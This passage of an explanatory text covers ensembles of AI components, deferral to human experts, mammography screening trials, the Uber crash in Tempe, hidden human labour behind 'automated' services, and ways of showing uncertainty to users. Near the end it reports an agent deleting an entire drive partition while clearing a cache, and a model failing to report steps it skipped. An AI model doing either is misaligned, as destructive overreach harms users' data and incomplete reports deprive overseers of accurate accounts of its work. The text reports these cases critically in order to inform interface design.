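In synthesis, a model writes one answer from several drafts, so there are no votes to count. If two drafts describe a referral as routine and one mentions possible cancer, the combined note may leave out the cancer or mention it so weakly that the clerk overlooks it. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared synthesis with having judges pick the best draft. On 42 tasks, a panel of models never preferred the combined answer to one from a single strong model, while the picked draft had a win rate of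 81%. Separate judges confirmed the direction of the results, but win rates shrank by 53–67%, partly because the original judges had favoured drafts they had helped to pick. Picking a draft also hides dissent unless the system keeps the rejected drafts.

### Designs that report the split

Some safety systems treat disagreement as a reason to stop. Knight and Leveson describe the system that controlled the wing flaps and slats on the Airbus A310. It ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough. The crew could then fly and land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. These systems didn't have to determine which program was right, but they needed a safe fallback and couldn't catch an error that both programs shared.

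The referral service has a similar fallback, because staff can read the letter themselves. The combiner could send them any letter on which the readers differ, along with each reading and abstention. If three readers each misread 10% of letters independently, staff would receive 270 letters a day, so the hospital might limit the rule to differences that would change a patient's priority.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 language models to check whether other models' outputs were valid. The checkers often accepted invalid outputs, so the researchers used a *minority veto*, which lets a small number of "invalid" votes overrule the rest. Because this rule counts only "invalid" votes, a checker that returns nothing does not distort the result as it can in a simple majority vote. The veto still cannot help when no checker recognises the fault.

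For written answers, *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes publishing the summary of a debate only if the system can trace nearly all of the summary to sources. Otherwise, the system produces a "Divergence Report" listing the conflicting positions and the missing evidence. This check would expose a consensus that the summarising model made up, but a false claim shared by every debater could pass if a source contained it.

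A system can also check for disagreement without having a second model generate its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the second model reads the first model's answer, and software measures how improbable the words are according to the second model. On three benchmarks, this measure identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. It is therefore a useful addition to a component's rule for abstaining, especially when the component is confident but wrong.

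*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right and disagreement as strong evidence that it needs checking. The developers learned this during a migration project, when they tried a second model to save money and its disagreement with the first exposed a wrong translation that their checks had accepted.

### Different models or one model many times

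Developers can build an ensemble from different models or sample one model repeatedly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued for combining different models in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. In their design, several models write drafts, and further layers of models improve on them. A version using only open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with GPT-4's. GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

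Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared a mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which uses six drafts from the strongest of them, WizardLM. The same model combined the drafts in both methods. Self-MoA scored 65.7% and the mixture 59.1%. Alone, WizardLM scored 53.1% and the others between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixture used drafts from weaker models in place of some of WizardLM's.

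In a test of three specialised models, for general knowledge, code and mathematics, repeatedly sampling the best model for each subject beat all 13 mixtures tried. That requires knowing in advance which model is best for the request. On a single test combining the three subjects, two mixtures won, by 0.17 and 0.35 percentage points. All these models are now old, but the gap in performance between a mixture's members probably matters more than which models they are.

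Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the conflicting results by how well a system chooses among drafts. Let $M$ be the average quality of a mixed team's drafts, $O$ the average quality of the best draft for each task, and $\mu$ the average quality of the strongest model alone. Mixing helps if the selector gains more than a fraction

$$s^* = \frac{\mu - M}{O - M}$$

of the difference between a random pick and a perfect one. If $\mu = 70$, $M = 60$ and $O = 85$, the selector has to gain at least 40% of that difference. The model assumes that several drafts from one model offer almost nothing to choose from, and that blending drafts forfeits the benefit of a good one. Self-MoA's rise from 53.1% to 65.7% by blending drafts from one model suggests that neither assumption always holds.

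*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that when a system samples a model repeatedly and takes a vote, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Suppose a letter is urgent, but the model answers "urgent" 40% of the time and "soon" 60%. A vote of 101 samples would be right only about 2% of the time. The vote would typically split about 61 to 40, and the system could warn the clerk by reporting that count.

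These comparisons measured the quality of the final answer, but an ensemble meant to reveal limits needs at least one member that can handle what the others can't, or can flag it. Six samples from a model that never learned a style of handwriting all have the same gap. A weaker model trained on handwritten letters could expose the gap by disagreeing, even if including that model lowered the average quality.

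Buying models from different companies does not ensure that they fail independently. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes. The hospital would have to measure how often its readers fail together on letters that staff have already read, including enough handwritten ones to reveal a shared weakness in reading handwriting.

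## People as components: handover, review and hidden labour

Several text readers may all fail on a letter that a clerk can read easily. The referral service therefore sends its hardest letters to staff, who have so far read every one correctly. Real staff also make mistakes, and they may be busy or looking elsewhere when the software hands them work.

### When a person should take over

Under Chow's rule, the penalty for declining a case is the same whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel argued in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) that the penalty should depend on how well the next decision-maker would do, and called their approach learning to defer. Suppose a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows another illness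 especially well, the model should hand those cases over more readily.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the expected loss of the whole system as

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] + \ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the case, $y$ the right answer, $h(x)$ the model's answer and $m$ the person's. The function $r$ is 1 when the system defers and 0 when the model answers, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each case therefore adds the model's loss $\ell$ if the model answers, or the person's loss $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ if the system defers. If $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ is the same for every case, the problem reduces to Chow's.

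When every wrong answer costs 1 and nothing else matters, the best rule is to defer if

$$\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid x) \le \Pr(Y=M \mid x),$$

which means that the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess.

In the referral service, a wrong note costs 10 units and having staff read a letter costs 1. Suppose staff now make mistakes at these rates:

| Letters | Number | Text reader wrong | Staff wrong | Cost per letter, text reader | Cost per letter, staff |
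|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean printouts | 600 | 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary faxes | 250 | 4% | 3% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Faint faxes | 90 | 20% | 25% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Handwritten | 60 | 90% | 5% | 9.0 | 1.5 |

A text reader that declines whenever its chance of error is above 10% would send staff the faint faxes and the handwritten letters. Learning to defer sends them only the handwritten letters, because the software can raise the contrast of faint faxes and misreads fewer of them than staff do. Staff then read 60 letters instead of 150, and the expected number of wrong notes falls from 41.5 to 37. If staff time were free, the ordinary faxes would go to staff too, even though the text reader gets 96% of them right.

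This rule reduces errors without necessarily revealing them, since the text reader keeps the 90 faint faxes and misreads about 18.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. If the model gives probability $p_y$ to the right answer and $p_\perp$ to deferring, the training loss for one past case is

$$-\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_\perp.$$

The second term counts only if the person got the case right, so the model learns to defer on the kinds of case the person handles well. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 90% chance. Minimizing the expected loss leads the model to assign $0.6/1.9 \approx 0.32$ to its best answer and $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.47$ to deferring, so it defers.

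Training the two decisions together also lets the model specialise. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, a simple model trained on two groups of cases fits neither group well. If an expert handles one group, the model can concentrate on the other. A text reader trained this way might leave handwriting to staff, which is efficient while they are available, but it would probably read handwriting badly if the service had to run without them.

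Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss leads to the best rule if the choice of model is unrestricted. But *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early loss functions lack realizable consistency, which means training may fail to find a model that would make the combined system perfect, even when the developers' chosen family contains one. Later researchers have fixed this in some settings and extended the method to several experts.

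The method also needs records of how people decided similar cases. Madras and colleagues found real decisions hard to obtain, so they tested their method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent. They suggest pooling decisions from many people. Past records could still be misleading, because a clerk who once read a mix of letters might make more mistakes after a month of reading only the worst ones.

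### What passes between software and radiologist

Two breast-screening systems show different ways to divide the work. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a small deferral model that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. CoDoC does not require developers to retrain the diagnostic AI, which they often cannot do for regulatory or commercial reasons. Google researchers developed CoDoC and later published it in *Nature Medicine* (2023).

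The diagnostic AI gives each mammogram (a breast X-ray) a confidence score, and CoDoC receives only that score. It either accepts the AI's result or sends the image to clinicians, who read it as usual without any output from the AI. CoDoC learns when to defer to clinicians from past cases, each with a score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and smooths these estimates because cancers are rare.

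The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In British screening, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the system identified, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly cleared. The CoDoC rows use the settings chosen for higher specificity.

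| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading while finding as many cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Based on the table's figures, the fall in false positives is smaller, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, or about a fifth.

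The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the systems. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly. A deferral model that receives only this score cannot detect limits that the score does not reflect.

All of these results come from readings that clinicians had already made, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical. In a working clinic, a radiologist who received only deferred images would know that they were difficult for the software, and might read them differently. When CoDoC accepts the AI's opinion, no clinician looks at the image, so a cancer that the AI missed with high confidence would be a silent failure.

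In the MASAI trial in Sweden, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether a second radiologist also read it, and the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

| | CoDoC | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the score decides | Whether clinicians read the image | Whether one or two radiologists read it |
| What the radiologist receives | The image without AI output | The image with suspicious findings marked |
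| If the AI gives a cancer a low score | Possibly no human reading | One radiologist, perhaps with no mark to help |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

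According to epocrates, a medical reference service, sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than with standard screening, where it was 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence than CoDoC's retrospective test that software can safely take over part of the reading.

Some reports claimed more than the trial showed. ecancer wrote that AI support reduces later cancer diagnoses by 12%. The trial established that the interval cancer rate was no worse with AI, within a margin set in advance. The 12% difference is about 11 women, with roughly 53,000 in each group, and could easily be due to chance. epocrates describes the method as "AI-enabled single reading", although two radiologists still read some of the mammograms.

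### When people and AI do worse together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their business school, MIT Sloan, counts 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

The shortfall appeared in decision-making tasks. Combinations of people and AI did better when the people were already more accurate than the AI, and when the task was to create content, especially with generative AI.

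Suppose a clerk gets 80 of 100 letters right alone and the AI gets 90. The clerk then sees the AI's answers and overrules 12 of them, correcting 4 errors and spoiling 8 right answers. Together they get 86 right. The clerk has improved, but the hospital would have done better to use the AI alone. The pair can beat the AI only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, which is probably easier for someone who is better at the task than the AI. This may explain some of the difference that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

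CoDoC avoids this problem by using past results to choose one decision-maker for each case. In MASAI, the radiologists had to judge the software's marks themselves. The trial compared them with radiologists working without AI, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the AI did better than the AI alone.

An average over experiments is also little help in deciding whether a hospital should keep a person in the process. The clerk might spoil eight routine notes but correct four urgent ones, and the hospital could reasonably prefer to keep the clerk.

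### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with experimental driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

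The software used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its type and past movement. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the object's past movement. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators occasionally encountered people doing so.

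| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did | Signal to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately moving along the next lane and standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane, so planned to steer around her | None |
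| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so suppressed braking for 1 second | None |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began a plan to slow down gradually | Audible alert |

The software detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her, which was evidence that it could not identify her, but the system did not pass that evidence to the operator.

Uber built in the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Its software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then delayed braking for a second to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator.

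After that second, the software would brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as its limits allowed to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came too late for the operator to do more than start steering, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought their radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise between competing commands.

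Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems switched on, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Both companies' systems had limits, but with Volvo's switched off, only the operator could make up for the limits of Uber's.

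The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying close attention to automation that rarely fails.

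People are very poor at monitoring such systems, according to research the NTSB reviewed, and they detect failures less often when failures are rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

Uber's software did signal some of its limits. It would run only on mapped routes and alerted the operator before leaving them. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the software's first detection of the woman. An alert at first detection might have been early enough, though one earlier response is weak evidence. An alert for every object the software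 was unsure about might also have sounded so often that operators ignored it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed, and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. It gradually removed the one-second suppression. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's systems could stay on. It brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

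### People who hide what the software cannot do

In Tempe, a person failed to make up for the software's limits. People can also make up for them so well that nobody outside the company knows the limits exist. This is not a silent failure if the final output is right, but the company has still masked what its software cannot do.

US prosecutors allege that this happened at Nate, a shopping app that claimed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In April 2025, they announced charges against its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, of one count each of securities fraud and wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). The charges are only accusations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

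According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that the app worked without people except in certain "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Combs (2025) reports that the court papers also mention workers in Romania. From about autumn 2021, Nate allegedly also used simple automated programs, although Saniger had told investors that it did not use them.

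Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes called it a trade secret. If that is true, he hid Nate's own measurement of the limits of its automation. He raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about the technology. According to Fortune (2025), the charges followed a 2022 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nate used human labour instead of AI.

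A customer whose shoes arrived would have had no reason to suspect any of this. But an investor would expect the cost of each purchase to fall as an automated service grew, whereas a call centre needs more workers to handle more purchases. Hiding the workforce also hides the risk that the service will stop if the workers cannot reach their desks.

The facts about Amazon's Just Walk Out are in dispute. In shops that use it, customers take items and leave, and Amazon charges them for what its cameras and sensors recorded. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, The Information reported that about 1,000 workers in India checked up to 700 of every 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 50. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* dates the 700 figure to mid-2022 and gives the target as 20 to 50.

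Amazon (2024) denied that the system relied on people watching remotely. It said its staff label real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the models, and that the software produces receipts automatically, without staff watching live video. In another statement, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, Amazon said staff may also check a "small minority" of visits when the software cannot determine with complete confidence what someone bought. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* notes that Amazon also disputes the 70% figure.

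These accounts are partly compatible, since workers could check recordings without watching anyone live, but 70% of sales is not a small minority. The Information's figure may include recordings that staff labelled only for training, or the rate may have fallen since 2022. Neither of Amazon's statements includes the most useful figure, which is the share of receipts that a person checked or changed before Amazon charged the customer.

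Having a person check visits the software is unsure about is ordinary deferral, and probably good design. A retailer that licenses the system still needs to know how often this happens, because the frequency affects the cost, the wait for a receipt and who sees footage of its customers.

Some driverless taxi companies disclose similar work. In 2024, Waymo published a description of its remote staff, whom a car can contact when its software cannot interpret a situation, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane. The worker answers the query or suggests a path, while the software keeps driving. After press reports about remote staff at Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in November 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average.

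Outsiders can use such a rate to check a company's plans. If each of 100 cars independently needs help 3% of the time, an average of three need it at once, and more than six do about 3% of the time. Six workers would usually be enough. But if a power cut put out a city's traffic lights, dozens of cars might ask for help together, so the company would also need to say what a car does when nobody answers.

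## Showing users where the system's limits lie

Cruise's assistance rate describes a whole fleet, but a user usually needs to predict whether a particular answer is right, given the components that produced it. Two priority notes can look the same to the booking office even though one came from a clean printout and a full medical history, and the other from a faint fax while the records database was down. The text reader misreads 1% of clean printouts and 20% of faint faxes. An employee who knows only the average error rate will trust the second note too much and the first too little.

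### Limits that people can learn

People can work out a system's limits if they see enough of its mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game in which players had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. A player who accepted it gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The player could instead press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. If Marvin is right with probability $p$, accepting pays on average

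$$4p - 16(1-p) \text{ cents},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 80%. This is Chow's rule applied by the user instead of the component. The researchers chose at random which objects counted as defective, so players could not learn the task itself and had to learn when Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin failed on all small circles. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually overrode Marvin on small circles of any colour. Most of that player's mistakes came before round 45. Players did worse when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

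Random errors made learning much harder. When Marvin failed on most small circles but never on anything else, the share of players making the better choice still rose over time. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of all others, the share stayed close to the 50% expected from chance. Accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects still earned an average of $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent, compared with 4 cents without the random errors.

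These results are probably optimistic. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players, and the rest saw the right answer immediately after each choice, whereas a booking clerk may never find out that a note was wrong.

The limits of systems with several components also tend to be harder to learn. If the text reader fails on handwriting, the record search on patients who have changed their names, and the language model on rare diseases, the clerk has to learn three rules about when the system fails. A router that switches between models would add more rules.

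### What one good answer suggests about the next

People also form expectations about tasks they have not yet tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples in which a participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. For most random pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. When estimates did change, they followed patterns that a small language model could partly predict. That model predicted that seeing a wrong answer has, on average, a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer.

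These expectations can make a more capable model perform worse in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, and gives it 100 arithmetic questions. The user then assumes that the second model can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model gets everything right, while the second gets 67% right.

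Real models fail in similarly unexpected places. Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

Vafa and colleagues then calculated how well eight models matched people's expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight (0.569) for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be right, but the lowest (0.379) for users who require 99%. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

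However, the best score at the 99% threshold was only 0.392. At that threshold, the measure depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the scores imply that people would have put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at slightly over 60% for every model. The evidence that stronger models mislead people more is therefore weak, and the models are old. The results better support the simpler conclusion that seeing one earlier answer does little to help people spot the questions a model will fail.

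### What a model's doubt looks like to its reader

A component may have better information about its own errors than a user can get by reading its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference. In the first experiment, 122 people read models' explanations of their answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it.

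The researchers compared the two using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

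In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how confidently they were worded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which answers were correct.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, for example where "I am not sure" came with a low probability. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they were no more accurate when they had to answer the questions themselves. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they replaced a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% if they had kept it. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with, whereas a clerk who can open the scanned letter is much better placed to correct one.

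The exact wording of an answer's opening strongly affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The rate was also 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular doubt. The rates for individual phrases are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

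### What a hedge changes

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested whether such phrases lead to better decisions. The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also received answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant, which were right on four of the eight. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

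| Share of people's final answers that were right | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

These are estimates from statistical models, so the last two columns do not average exactly to the first. The overall improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant, but the improvement from impersonal ones was not.

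The researchers hedged a random half of the answers, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The improvement must therefore have come from general caution, which pays off when an AI is wrong half the time. People without the AI did best overall for the same reason. If an AI is right on a share $a$ of questions and people behave as they did here, unhedged answers leave them as accurate as people without the AI when

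$$88.5a + 33.0(1-a) = 77.9a + 64.7(1-a),$$

which gives $a \approx 75\%$. With first-person hedges, the break-even point falls to about 58%. Hedges therefore make a mediocre system less harmful, but many current products are more accurate than either figure on ordinary questions.

Hedging in the first person also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, which gives a supplier a reason to leave the hedges out.

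### Five ways to display the same trouble

A hedge does not identify which component had trouble. Designers can choose displays that contain more information:

| Display | Example in the referral service | What the clerk can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" | Check everything or nothing |
| Confidence figure | "57% chance that this priority is right" | Decide whether to check, but not where |
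| Notice at a handover | "The main model declined this letter, so a backup model wrote the note" | Apply what is known about the backup model |
| List of steps not completed | "Patient history not retrieved, records database down" | Retry later or look up the history |
| Label on each claim | "Weight loss 1.2 kg, from the text reader, page 1, line 7, handwritten" | Open the scan at that line |

The general warning is the same for every note, so it cannot help anyone tell a good note from a bad one. It does state in advance that the system has limits, which might be enough for legal purposes.

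A confidence figure varies from note to note, but its usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 75% for every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't use the figure to decide which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that AUC, a measure of this separation, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers means losing more than half of the valid ones, so a user would keep fewer than about 400 of 1,000 answers.

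People interpret confidence percentages differently. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, some the proportion of the answer that was accurate, and some the proportion that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

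Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, a speech bubble, source icons, source icons with hedged or confident wording, or nothing extra. People rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. The indicated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right, yet it affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small.

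The experiment measured impressions of a screenshot, not what people would do with the advice. The type of indicator made little difference, and the researchers detected no difference once participants learned whether the answer was right.

The last three displays in the table apply only to systems with several components. Fable 5, for example, shows a handover notice when it switches to Opus 4.8. Many users have never heard of either model, so telling them "this model makes more mistakes with drug doses" would help more than giving a version number.

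Users can act on a list of unfinished steps without having to interpret a probability. The list has to come from the software's record of what ran, because a language model may not report the steps it skipped, as Mythos 5 showed.

A label on each claim is the most precise option but takes up the most room. If a language model combines the letter, the history and the hospital's guidance in one sentence, the interface may also be unable to assign that sentence to a single source. Designers could label only the facts that determine the priority, such as symptoms, weights and dates.

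### Agents that work out of sight

Displays matter more when an agent carries out a long job and the user sees mainly the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies what can go wrong in such cases. An agent may retrieve, change and pass on information before it reaches the user, who then struggles to find out where it came from and whether anyone verified it. Users may also be unable to tell what the agent has done or plans to do next, and may regain control only after it has acted.

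In one case in the paper, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache of temporary files. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A useful notice would have appeared before the deletion and shown what the command was about to remove, since even a full and honest list of completed steps would have come too late.

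Users may not notice that they have stopped checking an AI's output. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that they could describe lapses in their oversight but often did not notice them at the time. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to evaluate an interface. In a second study, 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or flawed with no visible sign, while the researchers recorded where they looked and how well they did.

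### Joins that users can act on

An interface that showed every handover between components would be unreadable, so designers need a way to choose which ones to show. One approach is seamful design, which the computer scientist Matthew Chalmers and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s for mobile devices. Chalmers argued that people benefit from seeing some of the joins, or seams, between networks, sensors and programs, which designers at the time often tried to hide. For example, a phone's signal bars show a caller when reception is weak, so they can move to a window. Without the bars, they wouldn't know what to change when a call dropped.

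Chalmers' group built a game called *Treasure* around this idea. Players collected virtual coins in places without wireless coverage, then had to get back into coverage to bank them, so knowing where the network failed was part of playing well. Upol Ehsan and colleagues later extended the approach to AI in *Seamful XAI*, where the seams include mismatches between what designers assumed and how people use a system.

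Seamful design is compatible with Parnas's information hiding, which also kept a module's limits visible. A seam is worth showing if seeing it would change what the user does. For example, a "history unavailable" notice is worth showing, but a notice that the system switched between two equally good servers is not.

An experiment in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) shows that people can work around a system's limit when they know exactly what triggers it. People played a battle game with AI agents in which researchers had planted faults. One agent stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure the enemy out of that corner and keep using the agent instead of switching it off. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate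 than a more capable but unpredictable one, which fits what Bansal and colleagues found with Marvin.

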